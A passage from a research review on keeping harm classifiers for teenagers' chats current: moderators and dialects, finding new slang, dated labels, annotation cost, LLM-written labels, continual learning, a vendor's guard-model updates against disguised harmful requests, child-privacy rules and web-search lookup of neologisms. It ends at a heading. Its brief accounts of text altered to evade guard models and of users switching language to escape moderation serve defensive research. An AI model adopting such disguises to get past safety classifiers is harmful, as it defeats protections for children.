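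The idea is most convincing for grooming, where the words are often innocent in any language. But a model must interpret a message correctly before it can recognise the act. A rule about secrecy won't help a classifier that can't interpret "keep it lowkey". The audit also gives reason for doubt, because the guard models were worst at recognising implicit hate, which also lacks telltale words, in the two languages they seem to interpret least accurately.

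Acts aren't fully universal either. Whether a gift from an older cousin or a request not to tell the parents is alarming depends on how families live, and someone still has to decide when it is. The chat logs are almost all in English, and adults played the victims. A system that looks for acts also needs to read more of each conversation, so it would examine more private talk between teenagers who have done nothing wrong. Sabadin and colleagues raise most of these objections themselves. They work for or advise a company that develops this kind of system, so independent tests would be especially useful.

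The idea could still make data collection more efficient. Developers could write one set of guidelines about secrecy, threats and isolation, though they would still need native speakers in each country to supply examples in their own words. It would help less with ordinary insults, because deciding whether "aboki" insults someone requires knowing the word and the region.

### Moderators who don't speak the dialect

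If a classifier is unreliable in a language, a platform can send messages with uncertain classifications to people who speak the language, as Sabadin and colleagues recommend. Muhammad and colleagues advise against using models built on their data to remove content automatically and want native or near-native speakers to stay involved. However, many human moderators at large platforms review content in dialects they don't speak.

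Elswah and colleagues spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. They interviewed moderators, users and company representatives, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. Companies often assigned moderators from one country to posts from the whole region, and moderators said this caused many mistakes. A Moroccan moderator may have to judge a Tunisian post containing a word that means something different in Morocco. The moderators also worked long hours for low pay, with little psychological support. The study doesn't measure how often moderators were wrong, and people with a bad experience may have been more willing to talk.

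Users in all four groups complained about hate speech and harassment that stayed online. Tamil and Quechua speakers were also especially worried about wrongful removals. Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often didn't moderate those posts. Bullies could use Quechua to avoid moderation in the same way.

Failing to detect harmful posts in these languages can have serious consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite a Facebook-commissioned assessment that concluded the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. They also cite a 2023 Amnesty International report, which found that Meta's systems failed to respond properly to posts against Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Language coverage was only one of the problems in these cases, since Amnesty also found that Meta's algorithms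 had amplified such posts.

Money and organisation matter as well as data. *Think Outside the Data* (Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha, 2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on detecting harm in the same four languages. It traces many of the failures to systemic problems in how companies build moderation. Elswah's team found local researchers who had already collected dialect data, often with students and friends as annotators, but felt that technology companies ignored them.

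JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, has moderators review posts in their native language. Its users seem happier with the moderation, though Elswah and colleagues question whether this approach would work on a much larger platform. Trying it would still be easier than collecting millions of labelled messages, and the moderators' decisions could be used as training labels for the next classifier.

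## Finding new terms and relabelling old data

Moderators who know a language can label only the words that somebody has noticed. To keep its labels correct, a platform has to find new terms and terms whose meaning has changed, then review the examples it labelled under the old meaning.

Suppose that "cooked", in the sense of "finished" or "doomed", spreads through teenagers' group chats. One round of updating would go like this:

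1. Software compares recent messages with older ones and lists words that have become more common or have different neighbours. "Cooked" used to appear near "rice" and now appears near "exam".
2. The platform draws a random sample of messages containing the word, with the conversation around each one.
3. People who use the word say what it means in each message and whether the message is harmful.
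4. The platform stores every answer, including the minority's.
5. It records when each message was written, when people labelled it and which version of the guidelines they followed.
6. It searches the old training data for the word and relabels examples that would now teach a classifier the wrong meaning.

The platform then trains the classifier on the new labels and starts again.

### Searching 124 million strings for new words

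Rossini and van der Plas (2026), in *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms*, tried to automate the first step on 527 million Reddit posts from 2005 to 2024. The posts contained 124.6 million different strings of characters, most of them typos, usernames or words run together. The table shows how many strings remained after each filter.

| Filter | Strings left |
|---|---|
| None | 124,593,754 |
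| Remove strings known before 2015 | 113,909,871 |
| Remove strings that don't look like words | 23,955,763 |
| Remove words run together | 10,793,055 |
| Remove typos | 7,065,796 |
| Keep only strings used at least 100 times | 208,932 |
| Remove other languages | 174,973 |
| Majority vote of three language models | 10,499 |
| Check by a fourth model | 1,021 |

The frequency filter also restored strings that earlier filters had wrongly removed. For example, "Vtuber", a YouTuber who appears as an animated character, had looked like a typo for "tuber", but the filter restored it because people had used it 41,024 times.

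Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2 then sorted the strings into new words, names, foreign words and everything else. All three agreed on only 46% of them. Claude 4.5 Haiku made the final check and rejected 90% of the strings that the majority had labelled as new words.

Rossini examined the remaining 1,021 by hand and judged 599 (59%) to be genuine neologisms, including 134 names. The errors included "datingapp", misspellings of real ones and 61 foreign words, nearly half of which mixed Tagalog with English. Only one person did this check, so nobody knows how often a second annotator would have agreed.

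The pipeline detected 20 (38%) of 53 new words that dictionaries and similar sources had documented. The 33 it missed included "rizz", "skibidi" and "delulu" (delusional), which a platform for teenagers would want to detect. The first filter caused 26 of the misses, because the same string already existed with another meaning. "Rizz", for example, had been a character's name. The language models were strict, but they caused at most four of the misses on this list of well-known words.

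The method also can't find phrases such as "touch grass", spellings with digits or symbols, or old words with new meanings, such as "Karen". A full run takes two to three days, so a platform could repeat it every month. But a word that teenagers use mainly in private chats may never appear 100 times on Reddit.

### Finding old words with new meanings

Language models represent a word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. To compare two such lists, u and v, researchers often use cosine similarity:

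similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. In *Community-Specific Slang and Entity Detection via Semantic Shift in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Kruk, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) further trained a general model on posts from one Reddit community and looked for the words whose representation changed most. A platform could compare last year's messages with this year's in the same way.

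The evidence that this works is weak. Kruk and colleagues mostly judged the resulting word lists by eye. When they hid slang words in test sentences, the further-trained models predicted them no better than the original model did.

Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, started from 749 known hateful words and searched for others with a similarity to them of at least 0.75. They checked every candidate by hand and rejected 36%. They also had to clean the starting list, because one source included "India" as a slur, which would have led the search to the names of other countries. This method finds words that people use like known insults, so it would probably miss mock praise such as "let him cook", which appears in much the same contexts as real praise.

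### Why a label needs a date

If a word has more than one meaning, a single permanent label will be wrong for some messages. A platform that marks "curry" as hateful will flag recipes, but marking it as harmless would miss its use as a slur against South Asians. *HALTT*, the lexicon of hateful words, lists each sense separately. It has 117 senses for 19 words, and 44 of those senses are derogatory.

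The lexicon's dates are very coarse. The researchers compared American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 with online posts from 2001 to 2024 and did not date the individual senses. The lexicon therefore shows that "snowflake" gained an insulting sense between the two eras, but not whether a post from 2012 needs a new label. All 19 words went from neutral to insulting, so the lexicon does not help with slurs that a community has reclaimed.

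The researchers chose the words partly by asking two Gemini 3 models to play a linguist from the early 20th century and a modern one, and to pick the words that were hateful in each period. A word that only one linguist picked counted as changed. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their changed words on average, and runs of different models about 5%. The researchers pooled ten runs of each model, kept the 23 words that both models had found, and removed four by hand.

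They checked that the process recovered five words they already knew had changed, including "snowflake". But their instructions to the historical linguist had named "snowflake" as an example of an inoffensive word, which partly revealed the answer. The lexicon is a good model for recording senses, but it gives a poor estimate of how many words have changed.

*The BD-LSC Dataset* (Aloraini and Batista-Navarro, 2026) uses narrower periods. It records which senses of 79 words appeared in 1980–1999, 2000–2009 and 2010–2020, counting a sense as present if it had at least five clear uses. Two annotators working independently agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

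Even careful annotators can date a sense wrongly if their samples differ in size or source. "Brownie points" first appears in the dataset in 2010–2020, although the expression is decades older. The researchers had 73 sentences with "brownie" from the first period, all from published writing, and 819 from the last, all from Twitter. A sense that made up 2% of uses would appear once or twice in the first sample and about 16 times in the last. A platform that compares months should therefore use samples of similar size from the same kind of chat.

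Relabelling old messages is also difficult because what their writers meant hasn't changed. In 2005, "What a Karen" was probably a remark about somebody's name, but today it is an insult. A classifier for current messages should learn the current reading, but overwriting the old label would destroy the record of what the message meant. The platform can store both labels with their dates, then score a classifier against each version to see whether a change in results came from the model or from the labels. Users of Perspective API couldn't do this.

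### What the labelling costs

To decide how to treat a term, a platform needs to know what share of its uses are harmful. The number of randomly chosen messages it has to label is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the true share, E is the acceptable error and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Since p is unknown, the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For an error of 10 percentage points, n is 96.04, which rounds up to 97. With 50 terms a month and three annotators per message, that makes 50 × 97 × 3 = 14,550 judgements.

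*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of what labelling costs. Its six paid annotators labelled 5,000 German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants. Some comments had several annotators, so the work came to about 8,150 judgements, which took 26 hours and cost $416. That is about 5 cents and 11 to 12 seconds per judgement. At those rates, 14,550 judgements a month would cost about $740 and take 46 hours. Annotators who also had to read the surrounding conversation might need 30 seconds per judgement, or 121 hours a month. A large platform could easily afford either, but it would have more trouble finding enough people who know 50 new terms every month.

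An error of 10 points is also too large for some decisions. In the earlier example, 3% of messages containing "unalive" were harmful. A sample of 97 would include about three harmful messages, and the true share could then plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to almost 9%. Narrowing the error to 2 points would take about 280 messages for that one word.

The platform can save effort on plainly harmless terms by letting annotators stop after 29 random messages if they have found no harmful use. If 10% of a term's uses were harmful, the chance of finding none in 29 messages would be 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. If annotators stopped early on 40 of the 50 terms, the month's work would fall from 14,550 judgements to 6,390. However, a term with 5% harmful uses would often pass as harmless.

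### Letting the classifier choose what people label

Active learning is another way to save labels. The current classifier scores the unlabelled messages, and people first label those that should teach it most. A common choice is the messages with the highest entropy:

h(s) = −s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s)

Here s is the classifier's estimated probability that the message is harmful. The entropy is highest when s is 0.5, where the classifier is least certain, and falls to zero when s is 0 or 1.

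This is a poor way to find new meanings of old words. If a classifier confidently scores a mocking "let him cook" as harmless, at 0.02, the message goes to the back of the queue and nobody corrects the mistake.

*Self-Train, Then Buy* (Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan, 2026) tested several ways of choosing which texts humans should label. The researchers adapted small classifiers trained on one English hate speech collection to another, in six combinations. Llama 3 first labelled the new texts, and the classifier trained on the labels it gave with at least 85% confidence. The researchers then added human labels in batches. With human labels for 200 randomly chosen texts, the average AUC was 0.865 with Llama's labels and 0.765 without them. Using more sophisticated methods to choose the texts changed the result by less than 0.01.

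Between 7% and 35% of Llama's confident labels were wrong, depending on the collection. People found more of these errors when they labelled texts on which Llama and the small classifier disagreed: Llama had mislabelled 40% of those texts, compared with 26% of texts chosen at random. But if both models mislabel a text with a new word in the same way, this method won't find the error.

The combined method needed 200 to 800 human labels to beat the best system that used no human labels. This range may not apply elsewhere, since on one collection's official test set the version tested still did worse than Llama after 2,000 labels. The experiment also moved classifiers between old collections, so it did not test a move from old slang to new.

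Hakimi and colleagues tried four kinds of active learning, and none reliably beat random selection. They suspect this was because a language model had already narrowed the comments down to those about immigration. Messages that all contain the same new term are an even narrower set, so active learning would probably add little there. A platform needs random samples anyway, because the formula for the harmful share depends on random sampling.

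### Teenagers as annotators

The people who know the words best are often minors. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) describes cyberbullying research that compared the labels people gave their own posts with outsiders' labels. The outsiders were more cautious about labelling a post as bullying and less likely to notice implicit references to it.

But a 14-year-old shouldn't spend an afternoon reading threats and descriptions of self-harm. Hakimi's annotators knew in advance what they would see, could stop at any time without penalty and were paid the same however fast they worked. Researchers who recruit minors usually also need a parent's consent and approval from an ethics board. The teenagers whose messages are labelled also deserve privacy. Yu and colleagues let participants choose which chats to share, which respects their privacy but probably leaves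 out the most embarrassing chats.

Pay is a smaller problem, though it can be very low. Li and colleagues paid each young participant $15 for at least 350 judgements, or about 4 cents per judgement. Three adults checked the first 50 for reliability, which is questionable because the study was about what adults fail to notice.

It might be sensible for teenagers to explain a term using mild examples and for trained adults to label the severe examples. The teenagers would need to explain when the term is hurtful as well as what it means, because adults who can define an expression often still miss its harmful use.

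### Majority votes and separate groups

Most datasets reduce several judgements to one label. *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram* (2025) had five people annotate each comment and, if three called it bullying and two didn't, discarded the two dissenting judgements.

If three adults and two teenagers judge a message and only the teenagers call it bullying, a majority vote records it as harmless. Recording the votes by age group preserves the disagreement, so the platform can send such messages to a moderator or ask more teenagers. However, two opinions are weak evidence about a whole age group, and estimating the share of each group that would call a message harmful requires enough annotators from both.

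Disagreement can also come from a badly designed question. In a pilot, Hakimi's annotators answered one broad question about hostility and barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.175. The researchers then asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and, separately, whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49 on a similar scale, which is only moderate. For slang, annotators could similarly be asked whether a message uses the word in its new sense, and then whether the message attacks anyone.

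The remaining disagreement between annotators helps show which labels are doubtful. An expert who labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the earlier answers agreed with the majority label on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the annotators had been unanimous. A platform that keeps only the majority label loses this information.

### Labels written by language models

Language models can label data far more cheaply than people. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 answer the same two questions for about a tenth of a cent per comment, compared with 8 cents for people. They then trained classifiers on 3,800 labels from GPT or 3,800 from people. The two were about equally good with three of the four base models tested, and the classifier trained on GPT's labels was better with the fourth. When the researchers used 24,774 GPT labels, which cost $28, the classifier beat the one trained on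 human labels, which cost $316, with three of the four base models.

The classifiers trained on GPT's labels were more confident in their errors than those trained on human labels. Their confidence was above 90% for 11% to 30% of their errors, compared with 2% to 14% for the others. More of these errors would therefore bypass the second check in a staged system like Roblox's.

The comments were about politics, so the experiment is only weak evidence about new slang. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro tested models on a more relevant task, choosing the right sense of ten words with both slang and standard meanings. GPT-4o did best overall, but no system had a macro F1 much above 0.5, mainly because rare slang senses were difficult. GPT-4o is now old, but Kim and colleagues found that newer models also recognise few words from the year of their training cutoff.

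Extra labels don't correct this kind of error. A model that mistakes a new insult for a compliment may label all 97 messages harmless, and the platform will then estimate that none are harmful. A vote among several models may not help, since they were trained on much the same text.

People also label words they don't know. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) acknowledges that unfamiliar slang almost certainly caused mistakes in its human labels. But people can say when they don't know a word, so a platform can give annotators that option and send the message to someone else.

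One remedy is to give the model a term's definition instead of relying on what it already knows. *From Utterances to Networks* (2026) gave models a Reddit post, a slang term and its definition, and asked whether the post used the term in that sense. Someone who knows the term still has to write the definition. A platform could also have three people label 30 of the 97 messages for each term and reject the model's labels if they often differed from the human ones. For 50 terms, that would take 4,500 judgements, less than a third of the number needed to have three people label every message.

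### What researchers have tried with teenagers

Only parts of this process have been studied with data from adolescents. Young users validated meanings for Mehta and Giunchiglia, Li's participants provided labels, and Yu used real chats, which adults labelled. The automated searches for new terms, the dated senses and the active learning experiments all used posts from general platforms, without separating teenagers from adults.

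Nobody appears to have had teenagers relabel the same messages a year or two later, which would show how quickly their labels go out of date. Li's collection would be an obvious place to start, but most of its texts seem to have only one young person's judgement. If a new participant disagreed, researchers couldn't tell whether the language had changed or the two teenagers had different opinions. The test would need several judgements per message in each round.

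## Retraining a classifier without losing what it knew

Once a platform has new labels for "cooked", it has to train the classifier on them. Continuing to train the existing model on only the new examples takes the least computation, but it can damage unrelated abilities. A neural network stores what it has learned in one shared set of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce errors on the new examples, even if this causes errors on old ones. A classifier trained on gaming slang may therefore get worse at recognising threats. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they call the methods for avoiding it continual learning.

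### Measuring forgetting

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, compare a model's current accuracy on old material with the best it ever achieved. If a(l, j) is the accuracy on test set j after update l, then after update k

forgetting = max a(l, j) − a(k, j), with the maximum taken over all earlier updates l < k

A classifier whose accuracy on old bullying messages has fallen from 90% to 78% has lost 12 percentage points to forgetting. Comparing each version only with the previous one could hide this loss, because four successive drops of three points might each look acceptable.

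A model can avoid forgetting by never changing, so Chaudhry and colleagues also measure the failure to learn, which they call intransigence. They take the accuracy on new material of a model trained on all the data at once and subtract the updated model's accuracy on the same material.

For a harm classifier, overall accuracy is a poor basis for either measure. Suppose a test set has 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages, and the old version gets 10% of each wrong. If the new version misses 20% of the harmful messages and flags no harmless ones, its accuracy is still 90%, so its measured forgetting is zero even though it misses twice as many harmful messages. A platform should calculate forgetting separately for the miss rate and the false-positive rate.

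Some forgetting is also desirable. If the old test set labels "What a Karen" harmless, a classifier that has correctly learned the insult will be marked wrong for flagging it. The platform therefore has to relabel its old test messages before it can use them to measure forgetting.

### Four ways to update a model

Full retraining starts from the base model and uses all the old and new examples. It largely avoids forgetting, but the platform has to keep every old example and correct the outdated labels. Retraining takes very little computation for small classifiers such as LionGuard 2, but a large guard model can take hours on expensive hardware.

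Replay is a compromise in which the platform stores a small sample of old examples and mixes them into each round of new training. Senarath and Purohit (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, compared replay with training on new data alone. They divided three hate speech collections by the group under attack, such as women or Muslims, and trained a small model on five groups in turn. For replay, the model could use up to 500 stored messages. The table shows average AUC on all five groups after the last round, with forgetting in brackets, in hundredths of AUC.

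| Collection | New data alone | Replay | Replay with word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 0.61 (33) | 0.84 (5) | 0.86 (2) |
| YouTube, Twitter and Reddit | 0.59 (21) | 0.70 (8) | 0.74 (5) |
| Twitter and Gab | 0.53 (3) | 0.55 (3) | 0.63 (0) |

Including a few hundred old messages in the retraining data prevented most of the forgetting in the first two collections. In the third, training on new data alone caused little forgetting, but only because the model had learned little to begin with.

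For the last column, the researchers also copied messages and swapped some words for related ones from Wiktionary, an online dictionary that covers slang. Choosing swaps whose dictionary sense fitted the message's label worked only slightly better than choosing them at random, so the benefit seems to come from more varied old examples, not from the slang definitions.

Add-on modules give a model a small set of extra numbers to train and leave the original model unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, Pandey (2026) trained the small language model BERT on four language tasks in turn. Updating the whole model caused an average of 19.9 points of forgetting, compared with 0.6 for LoRA. But LoRA's final accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for updating the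 whole model. When Pandey added two more tasks, LoRA's average forgetting stayed low but one task lost a lot of accuracy.

Other researchers found the opposite. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), a language model lost an average of 6.0 points on unrelated tests with LoRA and 1.9 when the researchers updated the whole model. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, also found that LoRA learned less and forgot more. These two studies used models that write text, which may explain the difference from Pandey's results, but a platform can't assume that an add-on module will protect old abilities. Combining LoRA with replay may be safer. In *GAIN* (2026), storing 16 passages from each earlier subject turned an 11.7% deterioration on old material into a 13.7% improvement.

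*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with five small guard models for different kinds of harm and a router that decides which of them should check a message. When a new kind of harm appears, developers train another guard model and leave the existing ones alone. This preserved the ability to identify the type of harm better than repeatedly training one guard model on new data. But retraining the router still required a 20% sample of all the data, old and new, and a single guard model trained on everything at once identified the type of harm almost as well, with an average F1 of 70.5 compared with 71.0. The design suits a new category of harm better than new slang, because a word like "cooked" can appear in bullying, a cry for help or a joke about homework.

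### ContiGuard and altered text

*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies continual learning to a problem closer to algospeak. The researchers altered English comments in nine ways and trained a BERT classifier on one type of alteration after another, trying four different orders. Six types change the letters, one replaces phrases with abbreviations or slang, and two surround the comment with extra text. Each type has 2,584 training comments and 1,294 test comments, some toxic and some harmless.

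ContiGuard first asks GPT-4o-mini what the altered comment might mean and whether it contains signs of toxicity. BERT converts the comment and GPT-4o-mini's note into two lists of numbers, called features, which ContiGuard combines:

combined features = (x + w × a) / (1 + w)

Here x stands for the comment's features and a for the note's. The model learns to set the weight w from the difference between them. Training then minimises

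total loss = L_class + λ(L_more + L_less) + γ L_align

- L_class is the ordinary error on the toxic and harmless labels.
- L_more is the error when the program reverses the sign of every feature and the classifier must still give the right label. The researchers intend this to strengthen the features that separate toxic from harmless text.
- L_less concerns features that push the scores for "toxic" and "harmless" in the same direction and so don't help to separate them. It penalises the classifier if these features alone produce anything other than a 50:50 guess.
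- L_align penalises the classifier if its features for replayed old comments drift away from those of the previous version.

The constants λ and γ set the weights of the additional terms. The table shows average accuracy across all nine types after the last round of training, including results for versions of ContiGuard with parts removed.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ContiGuard | 86.5% |
| ContiGuard without L_more and L_less | 85.7% |
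| ContiGuard without L_align | 84.9% |
| ContiGuard without stored comments | 84.7% |
| ContiGuard without GPT-4o-mini's notes | 82.0% |
| BERT trained on all nine types at once | 85.9% |
| Best of eight earlier continual learning methods | 81.0% |
| BERT trained on each new type alone | 78.3% |
| Perspective API | 64.7% |

ContiGuard scored slightly higher than full retraining, even though it stores little old data. Its advantage came from the notes, without which it scored about four points lower than full retraining. The fully retrained classifier had no notes, and with them it might have outperformed ContiGuard. Replay and the feature terms each added less than two points. Perspective API scored low partly because the researchers kept comments that had fooled existing detectors when building the dataset.

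Once trained, ContiGuard can also run faster without the notes, processing about 220 comments a second. This version still beat GPT-4o-mini's own judgements on a separate set of comments that people had altered.

### From new spellings to new meanings

ContiGuard's results probably don't apply well to old words with new meanings. Its lowest accuracy, 80.6%, was on abbreviations and slang, the type most like teenage vocabulary. Even these terms came from existing online dictionaries, so GPT-4o-mini could probably already interpret them.

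The language model only has to recover the original word when a spelling is altered, but "let him cook" uses ordinary words in a slang sense. If the model hasn't learned that teenagers use a phrase as mockery, its note will give the innocent meaning and may make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. A current definition would help more than the model's guess in such cases.

Replay is also easier when only a word's spelling changes, because the old labels stay correct. When its meaning changes, replaying a stored comment can teach the classifier the outdated meaning in every later round. Training a classifier on successive disguises also doesn't necessarily prepare it for later language. In *Hatevolution*, a classifier did no better on the yearly posts after several rounds of adversarial training.

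### A guard model updated six times in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes updates to a guard model that the Chinese security company Sangfor sells to businesses. Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor, and Ming did the research as an intern there. The company released the first version on 30 March 2026, and the study follows six updates over the next few months. Three dealt with new ways of disguising harmful requests, and three with kinds of harm missing from the training data: false territorial claims, dangerous safety advice and help with gambling.

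Sangfor found many of the missed cases through customers, its own security tests and published research. It also ran a program on live traffic that measured how far each conversation was from its ten nearest training examples, using one minus the cosine similarity. The program kept conversations that were further away than 99% of the training examples were from one another, and grouped similar ones. Staff reviewed any group with at least 30 members. This search could reveal a new topic, but a familiar phrase with a new meaning would probably look much like the old training data and never reach the reviewers.

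For each confirmed problem, language models generated about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. For new kinds of harm, the harmless examples, such as advice against gambling, covered the same subject as the harmful ones. The system kept all the examples that the current guard model classified wrongly or with low confidence, plus some of the easier ones. It then retrained the guard model from the base model on everything it had kept from every round, rather than replaying only a small store of old examples.

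An update could go live only if it scored an F1 of at least 95 on the new problem and lost no more than 5 F1 points on any earlier problem. Otherwise, the system gave the model corrective training or generated new examples. After two failures, it handed the problem to staff.

| Problem, in order of update | F1 before any update | F1 after its own update | F1 after the sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|
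| First disguise | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Second disguise | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Third disguise | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

By Chaudhry's measure, applied to these F1 scores, forgetting was at most 0.8 points on any of the first five problems, but 3.3 points on a separate test that the researchers built from a published version of the first disguise. On six public benchmarks, the model ended between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than it started. Midway through, its score on one of them fell 4.4 points below its best before recovering.

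Ming and colleagues give false-positive rates for only two of the updates. For gambling, the rate on harmless look-alikes fell from 17.8% to 1.5%, while the miss rate fell from 57% to 1%. For the second disguise, the false-positive rate fell from 67% to 1.7%. They don't give a false-positive rate for ordinary traffic, the figure that matters most to a platform where nearly all messages are harmless.

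The results are impressive, and the team has released its test sets so others can check them. But the same team defined each problem, supervised the training data and built the tests. The test for dangerous advice also has only 184 messages. If the team used these tests to choose which versions to release, the scores will be a little too high.

Most updates took about 16 hours, including two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's earlier manual process. That doesn't include the time before somebody noticed the problem, which would probably be much longer for new slang.

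Over two months the system solved 14 of 15 problems. It failed on the other, which was in a low-resource language, because the language models that wrote the examples were weak in that language. The guard model also handles only single requests or exchanges, so the study doesn't cover grooming that develops over weeks. The product was not built for teenagers.

### Tests before release

No common method for preventing forgetting comes with a formal guarantee, as *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) points out, so a platform has to test each new version on older problems as well as the newest one. In one experiment, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updated a guard model ten times in a row and reported that it blocked every attack, but tested each update only on the attack the model had just learned. The result therefore doesn't show that the model still recognised the first attack after the tenth update.

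For an update that teaches the classifier "cooked", the tests might include messages like these:

| What to test | Example | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Old harms | "Nobody would miss you if you left" | Missed harm |
| Harmful uses of the new term | "ur cooked, everyone's seen the pics lol" | Missed harm |
| Harmless uses of the same term | "maths test tomorrow, I'm so cooked" | False alarm |
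| Dialects | "She be studying after school" | Mostly false alarms |
| Other languages and mixtures | "yaar tum late ho, bus chali gayi" | Both |

The platform needs harmful and harmless test messages in every dialect and language it serves. It should calculate error rates separately for each dialect and language, at the threshold it plans to use, because retraining can shift all the scores.

A release rule should compare each version with the best earlier one. Sangfor's rule let a score fall by up to 5 points from the previous version, so the score for an old ability could in theory have fallen 30 points over six updates without breaking the rule.

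But the best earlier score is partly luck. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90%, its score on 200 messages will typically be off by about 2 points. If five earlier versions were all equally good and the errors in their scores were independent, the best score would be about 2.5 points too high on average. A new version with the same accuracy would then appear to have lost about 2.5 points. Testing every version on the same messages reduces this problem, because the versions tend to misclassify the same ones.

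A platform can also run the new version alongside the old one on current messages, without acting on the new version's flags. People then need to label only a random sample of the messages where the two versions disagree, because any difference between their error rates must come from those messages. This shows which version is better, but not how much harm both miss.

### Keeping minors' messages

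Full retraining and replay both require stored messages, and the most useful ones for a harm classifier are often the most private. A store of 500 examples might include a child's account of self-harm or part of a groomer's conversation. Replay affects fewer children than keeping every message, but it may still keep messages about some of their worst experiences for years.

The US Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) lets companies keep personal information from children under 13 only as long as reasonably necessary for the specific purpose for which they collected it, and never indefinitely. According to Fenwick's *What the Amended COPPA Rule Means for Data Retention Practices*, companies had until 22 April 2026 to publish a retention policy that gives the purpose, the business need and a time limit. A permanent replay store of these children's identifiable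 messages would be hard to reconcile with the rule.

Mondaq's *The FTC's Updated COPPA Rule* explains that disclosing messages to an outside company for safety monitoring counts as part of the service, while disclosing them for AI training needs separate parental consent. Training a harm classifier arguably involves both, so its safety purpose may not remove the need for consent. Most teenagers fall outside this rule because they are over 12, though their messages are just as sensitive.

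A platform could delete stored messages after a fixed period and replace them with newer ones from consenting users. The classifier might then gradually lose the ability to detect an insult that disappears for two years and comes back. Removing names helps protect privacy, but the events a message describes can still identify someone.

Replay may also work without any stored messages. Marek and colleagues had language models generate text resembling their original training data, then penalised each model during later training for changing its predictions on that text. This nearly eliminated forgetting, except in small models that had little spare capacity to learn. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports similar success using public web text in place of the original data.

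Neither study tested harm detection. Ordinary generated or web text probably contains few examples of teenagers bullying one another, so retraining with it might preserve a guard model's general language ability but not its ability to recognise a taunt. A platform would still need some real messages for testing, kept with consent and for a limited time.

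## Supplying a word's current meaning at the moment of decision

A platform can also leave the model unchanged and supply a new word's meaning along with each message. Suppose a language model has to judge "ur cooked, everyone's seen the pics lol". The software adds a line to the model's instructions explaining that "cooked" can mean "doomed" and that teenagers use it both to complain about exams and to taunt one another. The model doesn't need to have learned the word in training, and when the meaning changes, the platform only has to edit that line.

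The definition can come from a glossary, the platform's written policy or a web search. It helps only if the software detects that the message needs one. This is easy for "skibidi", which doesn't resemble an ordinary word, but harder for "let him cook", where every word is familiar.

### How SeTox looks up a term

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, describe SeTox, a small language model that they trained to search the web for Chinese neologisms. One of their examples, "spring mountain philosophy", mocks people who scheme against the common good. It comes from a gala in February 2024, four months after the training cutoff of the model they started from. SeTox handles such a message in five steps:

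1. It picks out a term that it doesn't know or that seems out of place.
2. It sends that term to Google.
3. It reads the search results.
4. It works out what the whole message means with the term's current sense.
5. It labels the message safe or unsafe and explains why.

Without the search, the original model invented a meaning for "spring mountain philosophy" and gave the wrong label.

To train and test SeTox, the researchers first built a lexicon of harmful neologisms. They collected candidates from online slang dictionaries, earlier datasets and the social network Weibo. They then used a larger model, Qwen3-Max, to classify whether people used each term harmfully, based on the top nine Google results for it. Four annotators aged 22 to 37 checked the classifications in two rounds. The final lexicon has 974 terms, such as "Android" for a person of supposedly low status.

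Qwen3-Max also wrote an example sentence for each term. The training set has 1,595 samples: 484 with harmful neologisms, 511 with harmless ones and 600 without any. The main test set has 624 samples, 490 harmful and 134 harmless. The table shows the percentage of harmful test sentences that each system caught, with separate figures for terms that the original model, Qwen2.5-7B, could and couldn't explain.

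| System | All terms | Terms Qwen2.5-7B knew | Terms it didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 5.9 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 | 71.3 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 85.8 | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.8 | 92.1 | 91.5 |
| SeTox, trained without search | 87.6 | 90.7 | 85.2 |
| SeTox | 92.9 | 91.7 | 94.1 |

### How much the search contributes

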